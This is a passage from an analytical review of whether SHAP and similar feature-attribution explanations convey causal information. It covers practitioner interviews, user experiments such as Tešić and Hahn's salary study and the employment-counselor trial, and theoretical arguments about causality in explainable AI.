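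The shares don't answer the person's practical question, though. Suppose that the higher BMI alone would add 5 points and the shorter sleep alone would add 4. The Shapley values are then 6 for BMI and 5 for sleep. Bringing the BMI back to 25 while still sleeping 5 hours would leave only the 4 points from short sleep, a reduction of 7. Sleeping 7 hours at the same BMI would reduce the risk by 6. Doing both would reduce it by 11, which is less than 7 + 6 because either change alone already removes the 2 points from the interaction. An analyst whose causal model is good enough to compute the Shapley values can compute these three reductions directly, without averaging over orders.

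## What practitioners say they want from explanations

The claim that practitioners expect explanations to be causal can mean four different things. Take a doctor who sees a high SHAP score for blood pressure in a model that predicts strokes:

1. The doctor may *want* an explanation that shows what causes strokes.
2. The doctor may *believe* that SHAP scores already show this.
3. The doctor may *conclude* from the score that lowering this patient's blood pressure would make a stroke less likely.
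4. The doctor may *act* on that conclusion by prescribing a drug.

The first three can occur separately. People may want causal explanations because they know that SHAP doesn't provide them. Others may say, when asked, that SHAP shows only associations, but still draw a causal conclusion when they read a chart in a hurry. Researchers can use interviews and surveys to learn what people want and believe, but they need to run experiments or observe people at work to learn what they conclude and do.

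### The "holy grail of explainability"

The most direct evidence that practitioners want causal explanations comes from the interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020). The interviewees were about fifty people from about thirty organizations, in two groups.

The first group was about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led these interviews and asked the data scientists about their work, their difficulties in deploying models, and whether explanations would help. The second group was about thirty people from roughly twenty organizations, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops good practices for AI. About half were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors. The interviewers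 asked which kinds of explanation their organizations used, for whom, and in what context.

Feature importance was by far the most common technique in the second group, and Shapley values were its most common form. The main users were the engineers who built the models. They used the scores to debug the models and to check that the important features made sense. Most organizations did not show explanations to the people affected by the models' decisions.

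Causality comes up in a short passage about the interviewees' concerns. One chief scientist said, "Figuring out causal factors is the holy grail of explainability." Many organizations said they would be keen to use causal explanations if they were available.

This is good evidence that some organizations wanted causal explanations, but not that they believed SHAP to be causal. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since people don't usually use "holy grail" for something they already have. It also doesn't show what share of practitioners wanted causal explanations. Bhatt and colleagues give no number for "many", and none of the questions they list mentions causes, so we don't know what the other interviewees thought.

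It is also unclear whether the chief scientist used causal factors to mean the inputs that cause a model's output or the causes of the outcome in the world. Marginal Shapley values already address the inputs that cause the output, if imperfectly. Bhatt and colleagues seem to mean causes in the world when they object that gradients don't show whether a model captures "the underlying causal mechanism".

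It is also easy for practitioners to say they would use causal explanations if they existed. Producing them usually takes a causal graph or an experiment, and the interviews don't show whether these organizations would have been willing to provide either.

### Debugging a model

The data scientists in the first group mostly wanted information about their models, such as why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. One thought that 5 features might work as well as 60 and wondered how to assign importance when one feature affects another. Financial institutions wanted to check whether small changes to the inputs led to unexpectedly large changes in the output.

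Engineers also want to know when a model relies on a correlation, but they may have to supply the causal knowledge themselves. One company in the second group analyzed videos of drivers' faces. Its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The company considered this a fault, although relying on the mouth was fine for its smile detector. An attribution could show which part of the face each detector used, but the engineers needed to know about faces to decide which detector was wrong.

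Later studies also found that practitioners mainly wanted to understand and improve their models. In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) asked 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German, to define explainability. Five mentioned transparency and trust, and six mentioned understanding how a system reaches its decisions or improving it. One of the six said that explanations help people take "appropriate action". Whether this requires causal knowledge depends on the action.

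In a more recent survey, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of the 34 who had used methods that explain a model after training, 24 had used feature attribution. They could choose more than one goal:

| Goal of the explanation | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Understanding patterns in data | 20 of 34 (59%) |
| Enhancing trust | 20 of 34 (59%) |
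| Debugging and improving the model | 18 of 34 (53%) |
| Complying with regulations | 3 of 34 (9%) |

Finding causes is not among the goals in the published results. A researcher might have chosen "understanding patterns" in the hope of learning what causes a disease or only to describe the data, so the survey can't show how many respondents wanted causal explanations.

Convenience seems to matter a great deal to practitioners. Eighteen of the 34 practitioners chose their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while only 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. Such users may be reluctant to adopt a method that requires a causal graph, even if many of them would like causal answers.

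### Justifying a decision

People who have to defend a decision need reasons they can give to others. One company in the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues wanted to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another wanted to respond to complaints. A third worked with lenders whose support staff could tell an applicant something like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". This describes how the lender's model reached its result, but the applicant cannot change their age.

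Doctors and nurses often have to decide whether to take a computer's warning seriously. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The researchers showed them two cases in which a model had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate. In each case, two explanation methods listed different contributing factors or ranked the same factor differently.

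The disagreement did not greatly concern the participants as long as the warning was right. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Twelve said an explanation could prompt them to review the patient, or that they would weigh it against everything else they knew about them. This makes sense if they want to use the factors to decide where to look first, rather than to learn what caused the decline.

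Some practitioners did want causes. One nurse said that the system should warn of sepsis instead of just reacting to a temperature or a heart rate. Sepsis can cause both a fever and a fast pulse, so the nurse was asking for a causal explanation. An attribution can't provide it unless sepsis is one of the model's inputs.

Other clinicians wanted little explanation. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025) reports interviews about software that reads electrocardiograms. Most of the clinicians interviewed did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision if it was highly accurate. One wanted to know less, because clinicians already had too much to deal with.

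The systematic review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* counts 11 studies in which health professionals cared about which features a system used and how important they were. In the focus groups of *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, healthcare providers judged whether a prediction was credible by comparing the features that SHAP ranked highly with their own medical knowledge. This comparison doesn't require SHAP scores to measure causal effects.

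### Advising a patient

Causal questions are hardest to avoid when someone wants to change the outcome. Carriero and colleagues give the example of a cardiologist who tells a patient that their risk of cardiovascular disease is high. The patient will want to know why and what they can do about it, which Carriero and colleagues call "inherently causal questions". Their argument about what patients need is convincing, but they did not survey patients or doctors.

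Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, asked clinicians whether explanations would help them decide what to do. They interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven laboratory values, including hemoglobin and sodium, to predict when a patient's heart failure will get worse. Each participant saw a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactual explanations, and a simple rule for the same patient.

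Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, mostly because they could read it quickly. But six saw a use for the counterfactual explanations in choosing a treatment, while only four saw one for SHAP. One cardiologist said the counterfactuals showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue".

Others saw the danger in this. One feared that somebody would wrongly give a blood transfusion to raise the patient's hemoglobin. Another pointed out that doctors can't directly influence NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain, although lowering it reduced the predicted risk. Some of these clinicians liked the idea of explanations that point to a treatment, but others doubted that the ones they were shown could do so safely.

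A doctor in the Australian interviews would trust the system to prioritize patients, but not to choose a drug or dose.

### Setting policy

There is less evidence about people who set policy. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports interviews with 26 practitioners who had all used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twelve were policy researchers who used these methods to understand models that make financial decisions, such as approving loans. The interviewers asked participants how they used explanations and what form of explanation they would prefer. According to Habiba and colleagues, participants strongly preferred a dialogue to a single explanation.

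A policy researcher might want to know how a lender's model treats applicants, which is a question about the model, or whether a subsidy would help people repay their loans, which is a question about a real-world effect. A preference for dialogue is compatible with either question. Habiba and colleagues' sample included one person from a policymaking agency, who said a system needs explainability for people to accept it. Neither study shows how often policymakers want explanations to cover what a policy would do.

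### Believing that explanations are already causal

Even less is known about what people believe, because none of the questions these studies list is about whether attribution scores are causal. Some researchers say explicitly that the scores are not causal. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (October 2026) uses SHAP to explain a model that predicts live births after fertility treatment, and warns that a high score for embryo quality is not evidence that better embryos would raise the chance of a birth. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* (2026) gives a similar warning and adds that influential features may only be markers of disease severity.

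These researchers evidently distinguish feature importance from causation, but the people who receive their explanations may not. The fertility paper also recommends using SHAP explanations to counsel patients. A patient who hears that embryo quality counted most in the prediction could easily take this to mean that improving it would improve their chances.

The clearest signs that people believe attributions are causal come from those with no technical training. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 members of the public around Vancouver in 2019. Participants imagined using AI for tasks such as predicting their own risk of diabetes, and chose the explanations they would find useful from a set of cards. Some assumed that feature attributions were causal, usually when they wanted to improve the predicted outcome. One participant saw that body weight had a higher score than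 exercise and decided to focus on diet instead of going to the gym. But exercise may affect diabetes partly by reducing weight.

Jin and colleagues don't say how many participants made this assumption, and they invented the scores on the cards for the study. The interviews show that laypeople can read an attribution causally without anyone suggesting it, but not whether data scientists or doctors do the same.

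A doctor's remark can also sound more causal than it is. One cardiologist told Haas and colleagues that they would take the SHAP chart into account when choosing doses and would look into problems such as anemia. The cardiologist may have mistaken the scores for treatment effects, or may have meant that the chart would draw their attention to a low hemoglobin value, which they would then treat using medical knowledge.

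Practitioners' checks on explanations might not correct a mistaken belief. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents compared explanations with expert knowledge. Five did not check them but assumed they were correct because the explanations matched what they expected. If a known cause of a disease gets a high score, the explanation will pass such a check even if the score does not measure the size of the cause's effect.

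### The lack of a representative survey

No representative survey appears to have measured how many practitioners want causal explanations or believe that current ones are causal. The interviewers in Germany and Australia found many of their participants through professional contacts and referrals. This is a reasonable way to discover what needs exist, but not how common they are. About 70% of the 34 respondents in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues were academics, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Even if the 34 had been a random sample, the 59% who wanted to understand patterns in data would be consistent with a true share of about 42% to 74%.

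More interviews of the same kind would not fill this gap. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports interviews conducted in 2025 with 20 people, who were asked whether explanations mattered more to them for some tasks than for others. This is a good way to learn how needs differ between roles, but a wish for causal explanations would come up only if an interviewee happened to mention it. A survey would have to ask respondents directly whether a high importance score means that changing the feature would change the prediction, the outcome, both or neither. It would also have to ask separately which of these they want to know, and whether they would draw a causal graph or run an experiment to find out.

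## What people conclude from explanations

Researchers have studied how members of the public, employment counselors and data scientists respond to explanations. Published papers are further evidence, because researchers who use SHAP state their conclusions in them.

### Advice for a friend who wants to earn more

The most direct test of a causal conclusion is in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022), which reports two online experiments with a total of 364 people from the UK and Ireland. Participants imagined that a friend called Tom had asked for advice on getting a higher salary, then considered nine features one at a time. The features included an advanced degree, which could plausibly raise Tom's salary; an office plant, which seems irrelevant; and renting a penthouse, which is more likely to result from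 a high salary than to cause one.

The first experiment randomly divided 93 people into three groups. The control group heard nothing about AI. The prediction group learned that an AI system had used these features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The explanation group also saw a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for instance that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

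All participants answered the same questions on a scale from 0 to 100. In one, they rated whether they would expect people with the feature to earn more, which concerns association. In another, they rated whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature to raise his salary, which depends on the feature's real-world effect on salary. The counterfactual explanations described only how an input affects a prediction.

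| Groups compared | Difference in expectations | Difference in recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and control | p = .03 | p = .74 |
| Explanation and control | p = .002 | p < .001 |
| Explanation and prediction | p = .36 | p < .001 |

The explanations made people readier to recommend acting on a feature, while the prediction alone had no detectable effect on their advice. Expectations didn't differ significantly between the explanation and prediction groups, so people apparently did not just conclude that the features were better predictors than they had thought. (A p-value of .36 doesn't prove that their expectations were equal, however.)

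The change occurred among the seven more doubtful features. Ratings for an advanced degree and for the sector Tom worked in were already high in the control group, and the explanations didn't change them significantly. The overall effect was small, and group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation in recommendations. People who read that an office plant would have changed the prediction became somewhat more willing to recommend one, but their ratings were still low.

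The p-values may also be inaccurate. The reported effect size fits the test statistic only if the analysis treated all 837 ratings, nine from each person, as independent. Someone who rates one feature generously may do the same for the others, which would make the p-values too small. Large differences between the features would raise them.

Tešić and Hahn call the change in people's causal beliefs unjustified. That is a little strong, because learning that a feature is associated with higher salaries is some evidence that it raises them. But the explanations didn't clearly change which features people associated with higher salaries, so learning new associations would not easily explain why their causal beliefs changed.

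The result can't be applied directly to SHAP. A counterfactual such as "If Tom had owned an office plant" uses everyday causal language and points to something Tom could do, while a bar on a chart does neither. The experiment also used invented explanations in which each of the nine features could reverse the prediction by itself, which would be unusual in a real model. The interviews by Jin and colleagues suggest that some laypeople read importance scores causally, but measuring how much the scores change their advice would require a similar experiment with a SHAP chart instead of counterfactuals.

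### A note about correlation

The second experiment tested a remedy on 271 new participants. Half of them saw a note that a factor correlated with higher salary does not necessarily cause it. In the groups that heard about the AI system, the note also said that such systems learn correlations. In the explanation group, it added that the explanations were about these correlations too.

Without the note, the counterfactual explanations again made people more ready to recommend action. This time the prediction group also differed from the control group (p = .02), so a prediction alone may influence advice. Among people who saw explanations, those who also saw the note gave lower recommendation ratings than those who didn't (p = .01), and their ratings no longer differed significantly from those of the prediction groups. The note didn't significantly change what people expected the features to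 predict. A good correction shouldn't change those expectations, since the features could still be useful predictors.

The conditions favored the warning, though. It had a page to itself, and participants saw a reminder before they answered the questions. Telling people that a factor may not cause higher salaries, then asking whether Tom should adopt it to raise his salary, also comes close to giving them the answer. The session took less than nine minutes on average, so it can't show whether people would remember the warning the next time they used such a system.

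### Employment counselors who saw SHAP scores

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied professionals who used SHAP in their daily work. Counselors at a public employment service in the European Union judge whether each newly unemployed person has a low, medium or high risk of staying unemployed for at least a year. From October 2019 to June 2020, an XGBoost model suggested a risk level to 156 counselors in six job centers. In three randomly chosen centers, where 79 of the counselors worked, the screen also showed six features that SHAP had identified as important for the assessment. Counselors could keep or change the model's assessment, and they rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

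The researchers expected SHAP to do harm when it contradicted a counselor's existing beliefs. They inferred those beliefs, rather than asking about them, from which features were associated with counselors' changes to the model's assessment at centers without SHAP. Counselors there tended to lower the risk ratings of college graduates, whereas the model tended to rate graduates as higher risk. This was the only such conflict they identified.

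The main analysis covers 5,728 cases in which the model predicted a high risk. Final assessments were correct less often in the SHAP centers than in the other centers, by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six features and by 13.9 points when it was. For centers without SHAP, the researchers worked out which features the screen would have shown. Both figures account for the model's risk score and the time of year.

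A second regression separates the predictions that counselors kept from those they overrode. Adding up its coefficients gives the following differences in accuracy between the SHAP centers and the others, in percentage points:

| | Counselor kept the prediction | Counselor overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| College education not among the six features | −2.4 | +2.3 |
| College education among the six features | −7.3 | −19.2 |

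The largest drop, 19.2 points, is for overridden predictions, but SHAP didn't necessarily make counselors worse at judging the same people. When a counselor keeps a prediction, the final assessment is the model's own, and showing SHAP can't make the model less accurate. The 7.3-point drop for kept predictions must therefore come from which predictions counselors chose to keep, from differences between the centers, or from chance. The same factors could contribute to the drop for overridden predictions.

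The small number of centers is a more serious limitation. There are only 20 ways to choose three of the six centers, so even the most extreme result would have a 1 in 20 chance of arising from the random choice alone. The paper gives a p-value below .001 for the effect of showing college education, but its standard errors are about as small as they would be if all 5,728 predictions were independent. The experiment also continued into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when counselors' usual beliefs about who finds work may have been less reliable than in other years.

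In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) looked at agreement instead of conflict. They identified the seven features that best predicted the counselors' final assessments, then compared cases where SHAP showed at least four of these features with cases where it showed none. The difference in confidence was 0.28 points larger in the SHAP centers than in the others, on the five-point scale. When the comparison group was cases with up to two of the features, the figure was only 0.03. They interpret this as confirmation bias, in which counselors feel surer of an assessment because the explanation matches what they already think.

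### Whether the counselors drew causal conclusions

Wan and colleagues argue that explanations lead to "causal overattribution". By this they mean that SHAP draws a counselor's attention to a feature that conflicts with the counselor's beliefs and away from other relevant features, so the counselor gives the conflicting feature too much causal weight. They cite psychological research in which people attributed more influence to whatever stood out. But the experiment measured only the counselors' risk assessments and their confidence in them, not what they thought about causes.

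The results fit other explanations equally well. A counselor who believes that graduates find work quickly may see college education on the list, decide that the model has made a mistake and discard its assessment. Another may think so much about the degree that they overlook a long period without work. Neither counselor has to believe that education causes or prevents unemployment, because their task was to predict an outcome, and a belief about association is enough for that.

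The earlier paper has the same gap. Its example is a SHAP explanation in which being over 56 contributes to a high risk. Wan and colleagues think counselors are likely to misread this as a causal relationship between age and long-term unemployment, and they recommend explicitly discouraging such readings. They also call the seven features "strong causes" in the counselors' mental models. But they identified these features by regressing the counselors' assessments on the candidates' characteristics, which shows which characteristics went with high assessments, not whether counselors thought of them as causes. The counselors had also seen the model's assessment before making their own, so some of the seven features may reflect the model's assessment more than the counselors' judgment.

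The experiment is good evidence that SHAP does not always improve decisions, but much weaker evidence that decisions failed to improve because people misread SHAP values as causal.

### Data scientists and a damaged dataset

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists with machine learning experience at a large technology company. Each received 1994 census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP to examine the model. The other six had an additive model and could see the curve it used for each feature.

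The researchers had damaged the data. For 10% of the people with high incomes, they changed the age to 38, the average, as analysts sometimes do when a value is missing. This made the predictions jump at age 38. Only four of the 11 participants expressed confusion or suspicion about this, or said more testing was needed. Three noticed that the data contained education twice. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

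One participant who accepted the jump wrote, "Age 38 seems to have the highest positive influence on income". The chart, which came from the additive model, correctly showed that the model gave 38-year-olds a higher score. But the participant wrote about income, not predicted income, and nothing special happens to people's income at 38. The remark shows how easily a reader can confuse the two without noticing, even when the model's workings are fully visible.

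Kaur and colleagues then showed the same data and charts to 197 data scientists in a survey and asked what the score on each chart represented. For charts of a single prediction, 5.6% gave an accurate description and 54.6% didn't understand the score at all. For charts of overall importance, the figures were 1.9% and 48%. Those who misunderstood often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers.

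The researchers showed about half of the participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. This made people less confident in the model but did not significantly change how reasonable they found the explanations. Some participants came up with their own reasons for what they saw. One, looking at genuine SHAP charts, approved of the higher predictions for widowed people "since they are more likely to inherit assets". The participant used this causal story about the world as evidence that the model was sound.

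Kaur and colleagues' survey wasn't designed to measure how common such stories are. Its eight preregistered outcomes included accuracy in reading the charts and willingness to deploy the model, but none concerned whether people thought the features caused income. Mistaking a SHAP value for a prediction is a more basic error than mistaking it for a causal effect, and a warning about correlation and causation wouldn't correct it.

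### A review of 181 business papers

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* examines 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME to study business questions. It classifies 42.5% of them as making problematic inferences because they treated an explanation of a model as evidence about the data. The rates were lower in the three lists of leading journals it checked, at 14.0%, 14.3% and 17.4%.

These percentages correspond to 77 of the 181 papers, including 9 of the 56 in leading journals. The remaining 68 are among the other 125 papers, or 54% of them. The overall figure therefore depends on the number of papers from leading journals, which the reviewers searched for separately. They stopped their general search once they had found 150 suitable papers among more than a thousand results, so the 42.5% describes their collection and isn't an estimate for business research as a whole.

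It is also not the share of papers that made causal claims. The reviewers used GPT-5.2 alongside human readers, and their instructions to it say that the review "is NOT about causality". A statement that a feature is associated with the outcome was enough, if the evidence for it came from SHAP or LIME. Take a model that predicts which customers will leave a company:

| Statement based on SHAP | What it is about | Counts towards the problematic category? |
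|---|---|---|
| Complaints raise the predicted probability that a customer leaves | The model | No |
| Customers who complain more are more likely to leave | An association in the data | Yes |
| Complaints make customers leave | A cause in the world | Yes |

The middle row is worth including because a SHAP score can be wrong about associations too. In the diabetes example, a big breakfast had a negative score although breakfast and diabetes were unrelated. But a paper with only statements like the one in the middle row contains no claim that changing a feature would change the outcome.

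A paper also had to derive practical recommendations from the explanations for GPT-5.2 to label it as misuse. Only some of these recommendations require a causal effect. A company can use an association to decide which customers to call first, but preventing complaints will keep more customers only if complaints contribute to their leaving. One of the review's examples of typical wording presents feature rankings to policymakers as evidence for strategies to improve an outcome, which requires a causal effect. The review doesn't report how many papers made recommendations of this kind.

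Two details of the method make the figure harder to interpret. A paper did not get the label if it said anywhere that its explanations applied only to the model, even if it went on to make causal claims. The published criteria also require a severity of 4, but the scale in the instructions stops at 3. The reviewers compared GPT-5.2's labels with human ones and reread the papers where the labels differed, so the final labels don't depend only on the severity cutoff.

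### Scores compared with known effects

The reviewers also tested how often such inferences would be correct. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases with 10, 20 or 30 features, using formulas, many of which included squares and products of features. Because they had written the formulas, they knew how each feature affected the outcome.

To test direction, they changed one feature, kept the others fixed, and checked whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. This test favors SHAP because it assumes a careful reader who looks at changes in a score rather than its sign. In the earlier example of f(x) = x², the score at x = 0.5 is negative, but it rises with x, as the output does.

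To test strength, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, once for the trained model and once for the true formula. They then computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

SHAP and LIME both did well on average, and SHAP did better, but some datasets had much worse results. The lowest correlation for SHAP's rankings was about 0.5, which means that in a list of ten features, a feature is typically about three places from its correct position. LIME's lowest score for direction was about 0.5, no better than chance.

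More accurate models had more accurate explanations. When a model's accuracy was 5 percentage points higher, SHAP's direction score was about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But accuracy did not guarantee accurate explanations. The reviewers trained ten models on each dataset, with accuracies within 3 percentage points of each other. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another.

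Analysts can use this disagreement as a warning sign, because they can train several models and compare them without knowing the true effects. In datasets where the ten models had similar SHAP rankings, the rankings tended to be closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79. For direction the correlation was only 0.33, so agreement is a much weaker guide to whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome. It is unclear whether averaging the models' explanations helps, because the main text reports that it improved SHAP's direction score and the appendix reports that it made the score significantly worse.

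The simulations leave out most of the problems that make causal inference hard. They contain no hidden confounders, no feature that causes another and no feature that results from the outcome. All the features are independent except for one pair, which are exact duplicates in a third of the datasets. The errors therefore come mainly from models that learned the formula imperfectly. In data with a hidden confounder, every accurate model could lead to the same wrong conclusion, as would probably happen with insulin and kidney disease.

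### Disclaimers next to practical advice

A disclaimer kept a paper out of the problematic category, but readers may still draw causal conclusions despite it. Two medical papers from 2026 illustrate why, though they can't show how common the problem is.

*Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* is about patients who take GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, for diabetes or obesity. The researchers warn against causal readings in two figure captions, the discussion and the limitations. In their conclusion, they nevertheless call body measurements "central determinants" of weight improvement and describe the duration of diabetes and other features as "key drivers" of blood sugar control.

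The strongest predictors of weight improvement were a low body mass index (BMI) and a low body weight at the start. A simple explanation is that the researchers counted patients as improved if their BMI was below 30 at follow-up. A patient who starts at 31 has to lose about 3% of their weight to get there, while one who starts at 40 has to lose 25%. The researchers instead suggest that lighter patients may respond better to the drug because they have less insulin resistance and inflammation. The SHAP result gives little support for this causal hypothesis, and the researchers also cite a meta-analysis of randomized trials in which heavier patients benefited more.

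Their own sensitivity analysis also points to the definition. When they defined improvement as losing at least 5% of body weight, the model's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.72. They also tried removing starting BMI from the model. The AUROC fell only to 0.90, so they conclude that the definition was not solely responsible. But they describe removing only BMI, and body weight contains much of the same information.

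The paper suggests that explanations might help clinicians with "earlier monitoring or therapeutic optimization", once other researchers have validated the models. Clinicians need a good prediction to decide whom to monitor, but to choose a better treatment they need to know what the treatment would do. According to the disclaimers, SHAP can't show this.

Acting on a score can be difficult for a more mundane reason, which is that the name of a feature may not say what it measures. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, the study of fertility treatment, aims to provide "clinically actionable explanations". Embryo quality came second in importance, with an average absolute SHAP value of 0.451, just behind the woman's age at 0.494. But the feature combines the quality of the embryos with the number transferred:

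| Level of "embryo quality" | Embryos transferred | High-quality embryos among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |

A clinic could move a patient from level 3 to level 5 by transferring a second good embryo, or from level 1 to level 2 by transferring a second poor one, without improving the first. The researchers explain the scale in their methods and warn against treating it as a grade for each embryo. But the abstract calls the feature "embryo quality", so someone who reads only the abstract would not know that the score partly reflects how many embryos the clinic chose to transfer.

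The note that worked in Tešić and Hahn's experiment was much harder to overlook than a sentence under a figure, and nothing later contradicted it. Some researchers go beyond a disclaimer and test the causal question separately. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* recommends this and describes a 2023 study by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might matter for restaurant survival. They then estimated the features' effects with causal forests, a method for estimating treatment effects. In a 2022 manufacturing study, Senoner and colleagues used Shapley values to infer which production settings were related to quality, then checked the results in a real application.

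## Whether an explanation has to be causal to be useful

The argument that explanations have to be causal has four steps:

1. People ask why a model made a prediction because they want to act on the answer.
2. To act well, they need to know what their action would change in the world.
3. Ordinary feature attributions don't measure this.
4. Ordinary attributions therefore fail at their purpose.

The third step is mostly right, since an attribution equals a real-world effect only under conditions that seldom hold for every feature in a chart. The first two are more doubtful. In interviews, the main users of attributions were engineers who wanted to debug a model, and who therefore act on a program rather than on patients or borrowers.

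*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plečko and Bareinboim, 2025) builds on the philosopher David Lewis's view that an explanation summarizes an event's causal history. On that view, a SHAP chart of a stroke model doesn't explain anyone's stroke, but it could still be useful for other purposes.

### Causality in disguise

The most ambitious recent version of the argument comes from Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*. Explanation methods disagree with each other and fail basic checks, and many researchers blame the lack of a correct explanation to compare them with. Karimi replies that a correct answer exists, namely the causal model that governs the system, and that researchers have hardly tried to find it. The paper sorts the purposes of explanation into six questions:

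| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate it? |
| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? |
| Decision | Why did the model make this decision? Why would it differ for another input? |

Karimi then gives two theorems. The first states that the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions, because its equations and noise terms determine every probability, intervention effect and counterfactual. The second states that the true model is also necessary, because any other model gives a wrong answer to at least one question.

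Karimi also argues that causal explanations are more likely to remain correct when conditions change, because such changes usually affect only one causal mechanism.

The proposed remedy is to look for concepts that people understand, to replace inputs such as pixels, and then for the causal relations among those concepts. Because researchers can't expect to find the complete causal model, Karimi recommends approximate models that users help to correct. The true model would serve as an ideal that researchers approach but rarely have, like the best possible classifier in the theory of prediction.

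Karimi concedes, however, that explanations based on correlation "may suffice" for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, as long as nobody uses them to intervene. The amount of causal knowledge required then depends on the user's goal, which is a much weaker claim than the title suggests.

### What the theorems prove

The second theorem assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. It follows almost immediately that a wrong model gets at least one question wrong, but not that every question requires the true causal model.

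In the earlier sleep apnea example, what would happen if the patient lost weight depends on whether weight causes apnea or a gene causes both. But the program that predicts lost sleep is the same in both cases, so the explanation of how it turns inputs into outputs is also the same.

Karimi's proof treats this question as if the analyst had only records of past inputs and outputs, where a hidden variable might have influenced both. An analyst who has the program can rule out such a confounder by running the program on inputs they choose.

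Elsewhere in the paper, Karimi does separate the causal model of the world from that of the program. This makes the thesis easier to defend but changes its meaning. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* points out that attribution methods vary the inputs to study their causal effect on the output. These methods are already causal in that sense, even if they often measure the effect badly. A useful explanation of how a program works probably has to be causal in this sense, but it doesn't require a causal graph of the world.

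The strength of Karimi's argument about changing conditions also depends on whether the explanation is about the model or the world. In the hospital risk score used earlier, a 60-year-old's Shapley value for age would drop from 3 to 1.5 if the average age rose from 50 to 55, but raising the entered age by one year would still add 0.3 to the score. Reporting this input effect is enough to avoid the instability. The argument is stronger for claims about the world, such as how age is associated with kidney disease, because that association can reverse outside the hospital.

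Causal content is also not enough to make an explanation useful. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) distinguishes giving an explanation from extracting and displaying a causal chain. He thinks that for most AI models, a layperson couldn't interpret the chain however it was presented. Karimi agrees that even a perfect causal model of pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into familiar concepts.

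### Attributions as descriptions

Carriero and colleagues use a framework from the statistician Galit Shmueli, which distinguishes three reasons for building a statistical model:

| Aim | Medical example |
|---|---|
| Describe | Which characteristics are more common among women with breast cancer? |
| Predict | Does this X-ray show a broken femur? |
| Explain | What would happen to this patient's risk if they stopped smoking? |

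Carriero and colleagues argue that "explainable AI" is usually descriptive. An attribution describes the patterns a model uses to predict. Such a description can help with auditing a model, exploring data or finding hypotheses to test, but it is a poor basis for advising patients or judging whether a model makes medical sense. They don't expect causal attribution methods to support those last two uses soon, because these methods need a causal graph, which is rarely available for clinical models with many variables.

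Calling an attribution a "description" is useful only if we specify what it describes. Carriero and colleagues treat a description of the model as, by extension, a description of its training data. Reading an attribution this way can mislead even someone who makes no causal claim, as we saw with the negative score for a big breakfast in the diabetes example.

### Attributions as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare an attribution, which summarizes a complicated function in a few numbers, to a statistic such as an average, which summarizes a dataset in one. Either can be useful if it has an interpretation, meaning a clear connection to a question that people have. A counterfactual explanation has one because it answers what would need to change for the model to make a different prediction.

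Bordt and colleagues think that feature attributions generally lack an interpretation. The methods are all meant to measure importance, but they give very different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. People often misread even statistics whose meaning statisticians agree on, such as when they take a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. They are likely to misread numbers without an agreed meaning even more.

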